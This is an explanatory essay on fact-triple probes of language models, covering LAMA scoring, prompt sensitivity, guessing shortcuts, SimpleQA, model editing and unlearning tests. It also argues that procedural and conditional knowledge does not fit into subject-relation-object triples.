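# What fact-triple probes miss about the knowledge of language models

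## What a triple-style fact probe is and how it is scored

A fact probe is a test of what a language model knows about the world. The researcher starts with a fact triple, a record with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The researcher then hides one part, usually the object, and asks the model to fill it in. The prompt can be a short question ("What is the capital of France?") or a cloze prompt, which is a sentence with a blank, such as "The capital of France is ___". If the model gives the right answer, the researcher counts the fact as known. Triples come from knowledge bases, which are databases that link people, places and things by named relations. Many of the facts in these tests come from Wikidata, a public knowledge base that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. The cloze format is much older than language models; *Relational World Knowledge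 Representation in Contextual Language Models* (Safavi and Koutra, 2021) traces it to work by Taylor in 1953.

Developers use these small tests to compare models, and researchers use them to judge whether an edit to a model has worked or whether private or dangerous knowledge has been removed. But the results are limited evidence of what a model knows. If a model cannot complete "X was born in ___", it may never have stored X's birthplace, or it may have stored it and failed to produce it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that the second failure was more common in models such as GPT-5.2. If the model does fill the blank, that one answer doesn't show whether it can use the birthplace in other ways.

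### How a language model fills a blank

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, pieces of text that are often whole words and sometimes fragments. Given the text "The capital of France is", a next-word model such as one from the GPT family computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The model thus estimates p(w_t | w_1, ..., w_{t-1}), the probability of the token at position t given all the tokens before it. To write a sentence, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

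BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which dominated early work on fact probes, is trained to restore hidden words in a sentence from the words on both sides. It estimates p(w_i | w_1, ..., w_{i-1}, w_{i+1}, ..., w_N), so it is well suited to filling a blank in the middle of a sentence, as in "Dante was born in ___ in the year 1265". A next-word model can use only "Dante was born in" to fill the same blank.

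In both cases the output is a prediction about text. A high probability for "Paris" reflects the sentences in the model's training data, and the probability alone doesn't distinguish a fact from a familiar phrase. Researchers need a definition of knowledge before they can use the prediction to say what the model knows.

### The LAMA probe

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) say that a model knows a fact if it can predict the hidden object in a cloze sentence that expresses the fact. They built a test called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) on this definition. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) still credits LAMA with introducing cloze-style probing over triples and lists many later studies that extended it to other languages.

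Petroni and colleagues collected their facts from four sources. The largest set came from Wikidata, with 41 relations and at most 1,000 facts for each. Google-RE covered birthplaces, birth dates and places of death. They took commonsense statements, such as ones about what ravens can do, from the knowledge base ConceptNet, and they rewrote 305 questions from SQuAD, a reading test, as fill-in-the-blank sentences.

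"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" uses one handwritten template for each relation in its Wikidata and Google-RE sets. The template for birthplace is "S was born in O", where S is the subject and O the object. Replacing S with a name and O with a blank gives the prompt. The object is always the hidden part. The relation is never hidden because it can be worded in many ways ("works for", "is employed by"), so there would be no single right answer.

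Two restrictions kept the scoring simple. First, the object had to be a single token, which excludes a city like New York. Multi-token answers would have required extra choices about how the model searches for them, and Petroni and colleagues feared those choices would obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure. Second, all the models had to choose from the same list of words. ELMo, an older model in the comparison, had a vocabulary of about 800,000 tokens and BERT one of about 30,000, and a larger vocabulary contains more wrong answers that could outrank the right one. Petroni and colleagues therefore kept only the roughly 21,000 case-sensitive tokens that all the models shared.

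The model ranks all of these tokens by their probability of filling the blank. Precision at one (P@1) is the share of facts for which the right answer ranks first, and precision at ten (P@10) is the share for which it ranks in the first ten. Some subjects have several right answers, such as a country that has diplomatic relations with many others. In these cases, Petroni and colleagues removed every known right answer except the one being tested from the ranking, so that a model wasn't penalized for ranking another right answer higher.

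### One fact from triple to score

Wikidata records that the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in Florence. The template turns the triple (Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, place of birth, Florence) into the prompt "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___". Petroni and colleagues listed the five tokens that BERT-large ranked highest, with the logarithm of each probability: Rome (-1.8), Florence (-1.8), Naples (-1.9), Milan (-2.4) and Bologna (-2.5). These correspond to probabilities of roughly 17% each for Rome and Florence, 15% for Naples, 9% for Milan and 8% for Bologna.

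Rome ranks just ahead of Florence, the correct answer, by a margin too small to show at one decimal place. The fact therefore scores 0 at P@1 and 1 at P@10. If Florence had led by the same margin, P@1 would have counted the fact as known, even though the probabilities would be nearly the same. BERT-large completed "Adolphe Adam died in ___" with Paris at about 61% and London next at 3%. That fact would also score 1, because P@1 depends only on which answer ranks first, not on the size of its lead.

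The top prediction also has to match the recorded answer exactly. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", BERT-large ranked "dogs" first, but the recorded answer was "dog". For the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes, it predicted "Labour", where Wikidata has "Labor". It completed "Birds have ___" with "wings", which is true, but the ConceptNet sentence had "feathers". All three predictions count as failures at P@1.

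### What BERT scored

On the Wikidata facts BERT-large reached a P@1 of 32.3%. The figure hides large differences between kinds of relation.

| Kind of relation | Relations | Facts | P@1 of BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one (a country and its capital) | 2 | 937 | 74.5% |
| Many-to-one (people and their birthplace) | 23 | 20,006 | 34.2% |
| Many-to-many (countries and their diplomatic partners) | 16 | 13,096 | 24.3% |
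| All | 41 | 34,039 | 32.3% |

The overall score is an average over the 41 relations, so each counts equally regardless of how many facts it has. The 74.5% comes from only two relations, so it barely raises the overall score. A rule that always gives the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0% on the same facts. BERT-large did much worse on Google-RE, with 16.1% for birthplaces and 1.4% for birth dates.

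BERT-large scores higher if the right answer doesn't have to rank first. It ranked the right answer in its top ten for about 60% of the Wikidata facts and in its top hundred for about 80%. Most of its wrong answers were of the right type, such as a city when the answer was another city. Petroni and colleagues treat P@1 as a lower bound on a model's knowledge, because another wording might retrieve a fact that their one template missed.

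These scores are out of date. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, tested later models on facts from the same Wikidata collection. Llama3-70B, a next-word model from Meta, got 82% right when the prompt included four solved examples in the same wording. Zhao and colleagues had to change the test to run it on these models. They instructed the models to give the hidden word as a single word, and they relaxed the matching so that "a guitar" and "guitars" both count as correct when the answer is "guitar".

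The BEAR probe, as *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) describes it, compares whole sentences instead of having the model fill in a blank. For the triple (Balach Marri, died in, Afghanistan), the researcher writes "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", "Balach Marri died in Iran" and so on for a list of candidates. Each sentence's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, log P(x) = Σ log P(x_t | x_1, ..., x_{t-1}), and the candidate in the highest-scoring sentence counts as the model's answer. This method works for both BERT-like and next-word models.

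### Where the format lives on

Most people who follow AI now encounter fact probes as sets of short questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that each have one indisputable answer. One of them is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). This question can be written as a triple, with the 2010 award as subject, its recipient as relation and Sugeno as object. So can the knowledge questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), each of which is about a single fact and has a name, a number or a specific term as its answer.

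Free-form answers need a different kind of scoring. In SimpleQA, a second language model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues then take the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. In their tests, GPT-4o attempted nearly every question and got 38.2% of them right, for a combined score of 38.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 28.9% right, but it declined 35% of the questions and was right on 44.5% of the rest. This raised its combined score to 35.0, so it trailed GPT-4o by 3.4 points on that measure, compared with 9.3 points on the share of all questions answered correctly.

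How much a refusal should count is still unsettled. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page describes the research group's runs of a cleaned-up, 1,000-question version of SimpleQA that Google built. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began instructing models to give a best guess and retired all the scores it had measured without that instruction. Among the models it retested, the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%. Scores on this test have risen quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

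Research on model editing, which tries to change single facts inside a trained model, also uses triples. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and define an edit as replacing one object with another. In their running example, the model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", and the edit is meant to change the answer to "Paris". They check that the edited model gives the new object for both the edited statement and a paraphrase of it, and that its answer about an unrelated fact stays the same. The same group's CounterFact dataset holds 21,919 such edit requests, according to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), and draws partly on Wikidata.

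The practice has changed little since. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) still writes knowledge as triples and checks the edit, its paraphrases and its neighbours. Grading has become more lenient, though. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026), a language model grades completions by their meaning. It accepts "a mixture of Spanish and Portuguese" as a completion of "The language used by Leopoldo Lugones is", where the recorded answer is "Spanish".

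Fact probes are also common in tests of unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge, such as private details about a person. Developers use unlearning because retraining a large model without the unwanted material costs too much.

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning methods with 3,268 cloze prompts and 2,879 short questions about 200 famous people, whom the model is meant to forget. One prompt is "Stephen King was born in ___, Maine", where the answer is Portland. Each answer's score is based on how much of the reference text it reproduces in order, and the goal is a low score after unlearning. Thousands more prompts cover neighbouring facts that the model should keep, such as who played Jack Torrance in the film of *The Shining*. *RWKU* also includes adversarial prompts, designed to elicit knowledge that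 the plain ones miss. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses the same set of probes.

### Two other kinds of test

A multiple-choice test can cover the same facts as a fact probe, but it measures whether the model can pick out the right answer from the options it is shown. Random guessing scores 25% on a test with four options, compared with about 0.005% on LAMA, where the model chooses among 21,000 tokens. BEAR also uses a list of candidate answers, but doesn't show it to the model. WMDP, the best-known test of hazardous knowledge, is multiple choice and is used as a proxy for dangerous expertise in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

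In *PPU-Bench*, Guang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used several question formats to test models that handle both text and images on facts about 500 public figures. On one text-only set, before any unlearning, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right option 60% of the time. Its free answers reproduced on average 69% of the reference text, while its cloze completions reproduced only 17%. The 60% measures accuracy rather than overlap, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two figures. The gap between free answers and cloze completions is also partly due to the researchers' use of this same model's answers to filter the items. Even so, a reader who saw only the cloze score would form a very different view of the model.

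In AI research, "probe" can also mean a probing classifier, which *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines as a small separate model trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the internal states of the model under study. If the classifier succeeds, the internal states contain information about the property, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) urges care over what the presence of information can prove. In a fact probe, the researcher reads only the model's output, either a probability or a written answer, and does no extra training.

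### Three kinds of knowledge beyond the single fact

A triple consists of a subject, a relation and an object. Critics argue that much of what people know does not fit this form, and the dispute is mostly about three kinds of knowledge.

Procedural knowledge is knowing the steps of a task, their order, and how to notice and fix errors. Someone who can mend a flat bicycle tyre knows to find the hole before patching it. If the tyre goes soft again an hour later, they know to look for a second hole or a thorn still in the rubber.

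Conditional knowledge is knowing when a statement or a step holds, including its exceptions and thresholds. For example, water boils at 100 °C at sea level but at a lower temperature high in the mountains, so a cook who knows this boils potatoes for longer there.

Compositional knowledge is the ability to combine known facts or rules into an answer that no single one of them contains. For example, a shopper who knows that the shop closes at six and that the bus takes forty minutes can work out that she has to catch a bus by twenty past five.

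## The case that fact probes measure what a model knows

Researchers built fact probes to test single facts, and the case for using them that way is good. It starts from Petroni and colleagues' modest definition, under which a model knows a fact if it can predict the object, even without understanding the fact or having reasons for it. Engineers already apply about the same standard to a knowledge base, which has a fact if the right query returns the right entry.

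Petroni and colleagues defend their single template by comparing the language model to a knowledge base. For some relations, they found other wordings that did better and others that did worse, but they point out that a knowledge base is just as rigid. If it stores a relation as "works-for" and the user asks for "is-working-for", its accuracy is zero. Engineers measure a knowledge base by the one query it accepts, and a fixed template applies the same rule to a language model. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the model knows, because the facts it can complete under one template are a subset of those it can complete under some wording, and trying more wordings can only add facts. The argument also assumes that a model that completes the sentence correctly does so because it has the fact, and most of the trouble with fact probes comes from that assumption.

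The format also makes large tests practical, because the researcher has the right answers before the test starts and a program can do the marking. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge*, count 199,446 questions about 23,097 facts in ParaRel, a collection of reworded prompts. Researchers can also give the same items to very different systems. Petroni and colleagues compared BERT-large with a conventional program that extracts triples from text. They gave the program sentences that state each fact, along with perfect help in matching names, and it scored 33.8% on the Wikidata facts, only 1.5 points more than BERT-large.

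Perhaps the greatest merit of fact probes is that they give researchers control that essay questions don't. Each item concerns one subject, one relation and one object, so a researcher can search the training text for the fact, choose only facts about obscure people, or delete the fact from the training data and retrain the model.

### Wording, and answers longer than one word

A probe that uses a single template can miss a fact the model knows. Li and colleagues describe a model that correctly completes "War Horse is an American war film directed by ___" with Steven Spielberg, but completes "The director of the American war film War Horse is ___" with Keanu Reeves. Sometimes the prompt is at fault. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) contrasts the unclear "Obama is a ___ by profession" with the simpler "Obama worked as a ___".

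The obvious fix is to ask for each fact in several ways. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) added wordings mined from text and paraphrases of existing prompts, which together raised accuracy by 8%. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) then introduced ParaRel, a set of 328 wordings for 38 relations, and used it to measure consistency, the share of pairs of wordings for a fact on which the model gives the same answer. Consistency was generally low for BERT and lower for two of its successors, RoBERTa and ALBERT, although they beat BERT on other tasks.

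Zhao and colleagues went much further with a dataset called MyriadLAMA. They wrote five templates by hand for each of 41 relations and had GPT-4 paraphrase each template 19 times, for a total of 4,100 templates. They also varied the names of the subjects and accepted several names for an object, such as "UK" and "Britain". The table gives their results for a version of BERT and for Llama3-8B.

| Model and prompt | Average over all wordings | Best wording for each relation | Any wording that works for the fact |
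|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (whole-word version) | 13.6% | 45.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama3-8B, no examples | 34.3% | 71.0% | 87.6% |
| Llama3-8B, four solved examples in the same wording | 72.7% | 77.3% | 86.3% |

The first two columns support the lower-bound argument. Without examples, Llama3-8B is right about a third of the time with an average wording, but 71% of the time with the best wording for each relation. Four solved examples close most of that gap without any search for better wordings. The last column needs more caution because it counts a fact if any one of MyriadLAMA's roughly 260 prompts for that subject and relation succeeds. A model whose answer changes from prompt to prompt will eventually name the right continent by chance. Even with the four examples, Llama3-8B's answers agreed on only 40% of prompt pairs. Some of that disagreement is harmless because some questions have more than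 one correct answer. John Lennon, for example, played both the guitar and the piano.

Researchers have also found ways around LAMA's restriction to single-token answers. In 2022, Kalo and Fichtel built KAMEL, a set of questions about entities whose names take several tokens. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* instead compares whole sentences, as BEAR does, but divides each sentence's summed log-probability by its number of tokens. Otherwise, every extra token would lower the score, putting New York at a disadvantage against Boston. The paper then averages each candidate's score over five handwritten templates, so no single wording decides the answer.

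### Why a tuned prompt can learn the answers

Some researchers stopped writing prompts and let an optimizer find them. The optimizer takes a set of training facts for a relation, say several hundred people and their birthplaces, and adjusts the prompt until the model gets as many of them right as possible. The researcher then tests the prompt on facts about other people. AutoPrompt, an early method, searches over real tokens and often produces gibberish. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, dropped real tokens and adjusted numerical vectors of the kind that stand for words inside the model. Their method, OptiPrompt, predicted a further 6.4% of LAMA's facts.

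The people used to train the prompt and the people used to test it have similar birthplaces. If many in both groups come from London or Paris, the optimizer can raise the score with a prompt that makes those cities likely whoever the subject is. The higher score then reflects what the prompt learned about common answers, not what the model knows. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked whether such scores are still a lower bound on what a model knows, and ran control experiments to separate what a prompt learns from what it helps a model recall. A model with random weights makes a good control because it hasn't been trained on any text. According to *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of fact probing, optimized prompts can retrieve facts even from such models.

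Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, measured the effect on BERT-large. They hid the subject as well as the object ("___ was born in ___") to see which answers the model favours when the prompt names no subject. They then compared those answers with the actual distribution of answers in LAMA using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. On average, LAMA's handwritten prompts had a divergence of 12.27 and scored 30.4%, prompts mined from text had 10.40 and scored 39.5%, and AutoPrompt's had 10.27 and scored 40.4%. The effect is clearer in individual prompts for the city where a person worked. "X used to work in Y" scored 11%, while "X was born in Y", which expresses a different relation, scored 40%.

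Not all of the gain is guesswork. For citizenship, the score rose from 0% with LAMA's template, "X is Y citizen", to 43.6% with "X returned to Y". LAMA's template needs an adjective such as "French", but the recorded answer is a country, so the template was bound to fail. Cao and colleagues got almost the same gain by keeping the template and adding ten solved examples. Every answer that became correct had been a word of the wrong type before.

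Across all of LAMA's Wikidata relations, the ten examples raised BERT-large's accuracy from 30.4% to 36.2%. They helped mostly by clarifying what type of answer the question called for. They did little to help the model choose among answers of that type, where the correct answer moved up in the ranking in 33% of cases and down in 31%.

### Right answers without the fact

A probe's score is still a lower bound on what a model knows if the probe misses some facts, but not if the model guesses too many answers correctly. Suppose a model knows K of N facts. If the probe misses m of these, and the model correctly guesses g of the facts it doesn't know, its score is (K - m + g)/N. This is a lower bound on K/N only if g is no larger than m, and we can't work out g or m from the score alone.

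The simplest guessing rule ignores the subject and always gives the relation's most common answer. It scores 22.0% on LAMA's Wikidata facts, compared with 32.3% for BERT-large. The comparison is slightly unfair to BERT-large, because the rule takes its frequencies from the test answers. BERT-large may also know some of the facts the rule guesses correctly, such as that a particular person was born in Paris, so more than ten points of its score may reflect knowledge. The gap varies greatly by relation. For one-to-one relations such as capitals, Petroni and colleagues report 1.8% for the rule and 74.5% for BERT-large. For many-to-many relations such as diplomatic partners, they report 22.0% and 24.3%, so a score in that range is very weak evidence of knowledge.

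To remove the advantage of predicting common answers, Cao and colleagues built WIKI-UNI, a second set of facts with the same 41 relations as LAMA, in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. The five most common answers to a relation cover 48% of the facts in LAMA on average and only 8% in WIKI-UNI. BERT-large's predictions barely changed, with the five most frequent making up 58% of its answers on LAMA and 52% on WIKI-UNI, but its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. Cao and colleagues conclude that the earlier scores mainly measured how well the prompts fitted LAMA's answers.

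BERT-large scored about ten times higher on WIKI-UNI than the 1.7% it would get by always giving the same answer. Its score may have fallen on this test partly because it doesn't know some of the facts. WIKI-UNI's even spread of answers probably brings in more obscure places, and Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large does better on objects that its training text mentions often.

A guess can also draw on the subject's name. Sometimes the name contains the answer, as in "New York University is located in ___ city". Cao and colleagues removed such questions from their version of LAMA, which cut it from 29,522 facts to 25,698, by Li and colleagues' count. More often the name only hints at the answer. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists names that make the answer easy to guess among the main criticisms of LAMA, a criticism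 Poerner and colleagues made in 2020.

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested how changing the prompt affects a model's answers. They first inserted "not" into LAMA's prompts. The right answer to "X was born in ___" is wrong for "X was not born in ___", so a model that understood both sentences should give different answers. BERT-large gave the same top answer to both versions for 45% of many-to-one facts and 54% of many-to-many facts. It gave "fly" a probability of about 61% in "Birds can ___" and about 74% in "Birds cannot ___".

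They then put a misleading word in front of the prompt, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", which BERT-large completed with "talk". For this test they used only facts that BERT-large had got right, so its accuracy started at 100%. On many-to-one Wikidata facts, a random word ("Dinosaurs? Munich is located in ___") lowered accuracy by 22 points. A wrong answer that the model had already ranked fairly high ("Prussia?") lowered it by 60 points, and by 41 points when twenty neutral sentences separated that answer from the prompt. With a misleading word added, BERT-large got almost none of the 386 birthplaces from Google-RE right.

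BERT-large may have known the facts despite these results, just as someone who overlooks a "not" may still know where Munich is. The results do suggest that the model often picked a word because it goes with the subject, largely ignoring the stated relation between the two. Petroni and colleagues had raised that possibility themselves. The failure with negation also depended on training. Kassner and Schütze trained a small BERT on invented subjects, with as many negative sentences as positive ones. It correctly completed 90% of the sentences it had seen but only 20% of new ones. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it labelled all the new ones correctly.

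### Sorting recall from guesswork

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, developed a way to separate the right answers that a model recalls from those it reaches by a shortcut. They count an answer as recall only if it is correct and among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings. The subject must also be fairly well known, with more than 1,000 Wikipedia page views as the cutoff. Finally, the answer has to pass three filters:

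- The answer must not overlap with the subject's name.
- The name alone must not suggest the answer. To check this, they ask the model in which country or city the name is common.
- The prompt must not favour the answer when "he", "she" or "it" replaces the subject.

They also needed confident answers that the model could not have recalled, so they asked about invented people. GPT-2 XL, an early next-word prediction model from OpenAI, gave Japan as the citizenship of the fictional Hirashima Hideyoshi, presumably because of the name. It gave Canada for Balo Windhair, whose name offers no such clue, because the prompt itself favoured that answer.

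Saynova and colleagues then examined 1,209 items from CounterFact that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Meng and colleagues had treated these as known facts in their work on where models store knowledge. The filters flagged 510 of them: 335 for the prompt, 155 for the name and 20 for both. Only about 478 items passed the filters and had a well-known subject. Eight items contained "not", including "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of", for which CounterFact records the answer "medicine".

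The 510 cases are doubtful rather than proven errors, because a filter can show only that a shortcut was available, and the model may also have known the fact. The filters also miss some shortcuts, as Saynova and colleagues acknowledge. But the distinction between recall and shortcuts seems to correspond to a difference inside the models. The researchers disturbed a model's representation of the subject, then restored its internal states one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. For recalled facts, restoring states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had the largest effect. Shortcuts and guesses showed no such peak. A small classifier trained on these patterns could tell recall, shortcuts, guesses and ordinary text apart about three quarters of the time, compared with one quarter by chance.

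### What persists in 2025 and 2026

Most of these numbers come from old models, and the results on negation and misleading words in particular shouldn't be applied to current ones. Newer models are still sensitive to wording, however. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science, by about 12 to 13% in models with one to eight billion parameters. The frontier models in the study were also sensitive to phrasing.

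The best recent evidence on guessing comes from *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, published in September 2026, because its researchers controlled their models' training text. They took a small English model of 572 million parameters and continued its training on Persian text from which they had removed chosen facts. Their test has 500 triples in 20 relations, and the model chooses among five candidate objects for each. In the easy version, the four wrong objects are drawn at random from the same relation. The hard version uses close alternatives, which might include the country's largest other city for a capital, and are other major Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace.

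| Training of the model | Accuracy in Persian, hard version | Accuracy in Persian, easy version |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| English, then all the Persian text | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| The same, without sentences that contain both subject and object | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| The same, without any sentence that mentions the subject | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| The same, without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 61.4% |

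These results support fact probes. Removing every mention of the subjects lowered the score on the hard version by 14 points, while removing a similar amount of unrelated text did not lower it. A score that came only from habits of wording would not have fallen like that. The probe was sensitive to whether the model had been trained on text about the subject, as a test of factual knowledge should be. In the third row, removing only the sentences that name both subject and object left much of the score in place, probably because the surrounding text still connects the two. This shows how hard it is to be sure that a model has never been exposed to a fact.

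The same experiment shows that guessing remains a problem. The English-only model scored 31.4% on the easy Persian version, where chance is 20%, despite having no training in Persian. In English it scored 68.8% on the easy version and 55.2% on the hard one, so nearly 14 points depended on wrong answers that were easy to rule out.

The effect was largest for Persian subjects. The model that had read no Persian sentence about any of the subjects was tested in Persian on the facts about Persian subjects that it got right in English. It was right 55.2% of the time with random alternatives and 25.0% with close ones. A Persian name suggests an Iranian city, which is enough to pick the right answer when the other options are Paris and Tokyo, but not when they are Shiraz and Tabriz.

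Wording mattered here too, though less than it did for BERT. The standard deviation across the five templates was at most 5.2 points for any model. But replacing statements with questions reversed the order of two models, one trained on no Persian text about the subjects and the other only on neutral Persian sentences that mentioned their names. A small difference between two models may therefore depend on the format. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the study covers only one pair of languages, so its figures don't show how often a frontier model guesses from a name.

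### What a repaired probe can claim

The usual correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests fails here. If a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses the rest correctly at a rate g, its score is s = k + (1 - k)g, so k = (s - g)/(1 - g). For the model trained on all the Persian text, with the English-only model's score as the guessing rate, the hard version gives k = (46.6 - 26.0)/(100 - 26.0), or about 28%. The easy version gives 44% for the same facts. The English-only score is too low a guessing rate, because a model trained on Persian can use cues that the English-only model was not exposed to. Using wrong answers that are close to the right one helps more than applying the formula.

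Suppose a model prefers Florence to Rome and Naples as Conti's birthplace in most of a varied set of wordings, but doesn't give Florence for an invented composer with an Italian name. The model evidently connects Conti with Florence more strongly than his name or the prompt can explain, so in a reasonable sense it knows this fact. The share of facts that pass such a test is a cautious estimate of how many the model knows, but not a guaranteed lower bound, because the filters will miss some shortcuts. Failing the test is weaker evidence that the model doesn't know a fact, since it may have stored the fact without producing it.

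How strict a probe should be depends on its purpose. Safavi and Koutra observe that researchers reach different conclusions because they set their own standards for what a model should know. They also ask which cues a probe should allow. A developer who only wants to know how often users will get the right birthplace may not mind if the model infers some answers from people's names. Someone checking whether a model has learned or lost a particular fact has to rule those answers out.

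## The case that much knowledge does not fit in triples

Careful wording and well-chosen wrong answers make a fact probe better at measuring single facts, but critics object to the form of the question itself. Their objection doesn't depend on how any model performs. A triple holds only two things and one link between them, so it leaves out any order, condition, exception, second quantity or goal that a piece of knowledge also involves.

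### Changing a wheel

Suppose a driver with a flat tyre has parked on firm, level ground and set the handbrake. The rest of the job takes six steps:

1. Loosen the wheel nuts slightly with the wrench.
2. Jack up the car.
3. Take off the nuts and the flat wheel.
4. Fit the spare wheel and turn the nuts finger-tight.
5. Lower the car.
6. Tighten the nuts fully with the wrench.

A researcher could write triples for all the objects involved in changing a wheel, such as (wrench, used for, turning nuts), (jack, used for, lifting cars) and (wheel nuts, hold in place, wheel). A model could complete them all and still tell the driver to jack up the car before loosening the nuts. This is the wrong order because a raised wheel tends to turn with the wrench, and a hard pull can knock the car off the jack.

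Six steps for changing a wheel have 720 possible orders, and the triples about tools fit all of them. The triples also leave out the goal, which is a wheel that stays on. A driver who keeps that goal in mind will check the nuts again if the wheel wobbles a mile down the road, even though the list of steps has ended.

### Boiling water

"Water boils at 100 °C" seems ideal for a fact probe, with water as the subject, boiling point as the relation and 100 °C as the object. The statement holds at sea-level pressure, which is about 101 kilopascals (kPa). About 3,000 metres up a mountain, the pressure is only about 70 kPa. The Clausius-Clapeyron equation gives the boiling point there:

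1/T₂ = 1/T₁ - (R/L) ln(P₂/P₁)

T₁ and T₂ are the boiling temperatures in kelvins at the pressures P₁ and P₂. R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin, and L is the heat needed to turn a mole of water into vapour, about 40,700 joules. With T₁ = 373 K, P₁ = 101 kPa and P₂ = 70 kPa, T₂ is about 363 K, or 90 °C, so the bare triple is wrong by ten degrees on the mountain.

A boiling point given without comment refers to sea-level pressure, but that convention is not part of the triple, and a model can fill in "100" for water without knowing the convention. Under exact matching, a model that replies "It depends on the pressure" scores zero, even though its answer is more careful.

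Dropping a condition can do more harm in medicine. Anuyah, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CondRelBench*, cite a finding that having two or more births lowered the risk of breast cancer only among women who carry a BRCA1 mutation. The triple (two or more births, lowers, breast cancer risk) turns this into a claim about all women. They call this error relation overgeneralization, and they write conditional claims as (E₁, R, E₂ | C), where C is the condition. When a claim's condition is removed, they classify the text as giving too little evidence for the claim, rather than as contradicting it. The boiling-water triple differs in that we know it is false on the mountain.

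### Storing order and conditions

Engineers who build knowledge bases have long known about these problems and have several solutions. The order of the wheel steps needs only five more triples, starting with (loosening the nuts, precedes, jacking up the car). If A precedes B and B precedes C, then A precedes C, so five links between neighbouring steps settle the order of all 15 pairs. When the order of two steps doesn't matter, such as getting out the jack and getting out the spare wheel, the engineer can leave out the link between them. But the full order depends on every link. Without the one between loosening and jacking, the driver could loosen the nuts at any point, which leaves six possible orders.

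*Defining N-ary Relations on the Semantic Web* (Noy and Rector, 2006), a guide from the web standards body W3C, recommends adding a node for the relation itself when a fact has more than two participants. In one of its examples, a purchase becomes a node with links to a buyer, a seller, a book, a price and a purpose. Each of these five links is an ordinary triple, and the same method works for any number of participants.

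Wikidata adds information to a triple through qualifiers, which are further property-value pairs. In *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, Falquet and Aljalbout (2026) write a qualified statement as (s, p, v)[q₁: v₁, ..., qₙ: vₙ]. The table shows what qualifiers add to a bare triple.

| Missing part | Bare triple | Where the missing part can go | Source of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | (water, boiling point, 100 °C) | A qualifier, "under pressure" | Falquet and Aljalbout |
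| Date | (Peoria, population, 190,985) | A qualifier, "point in time: 1 April 2020" | Falquet and Aljalbout |
| Probability | (Christine, has diagnosis, breast tumour) | A node for the diagnosis, with links to the tumour and to "high" | Noy and Rector |
| Order | (flight 3177, visits, Dallas) | A node for each leg of the flight, with a link to the next leg | Noy and Rector |

Researchers in biology and medicine have built such conditions into their knowledge bases. *Constructing Information-Lossless Biological Knowledge Graphs from Conditional Statements* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) splits each finding into fact tuples and condition tuples. In one example, the fact is that alkaline pH increases the activity of certain channels, and the condition is that these channels were in a laboratory line of immune cells. *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering*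 (2026) gives each extracted fact a list of conditions, such as "during pregnancy". *A Comprehensive Survey on Automatic Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) illustrates the simplest case, time, with a four-part record, (Biden, job, vice president, 2009-2017).

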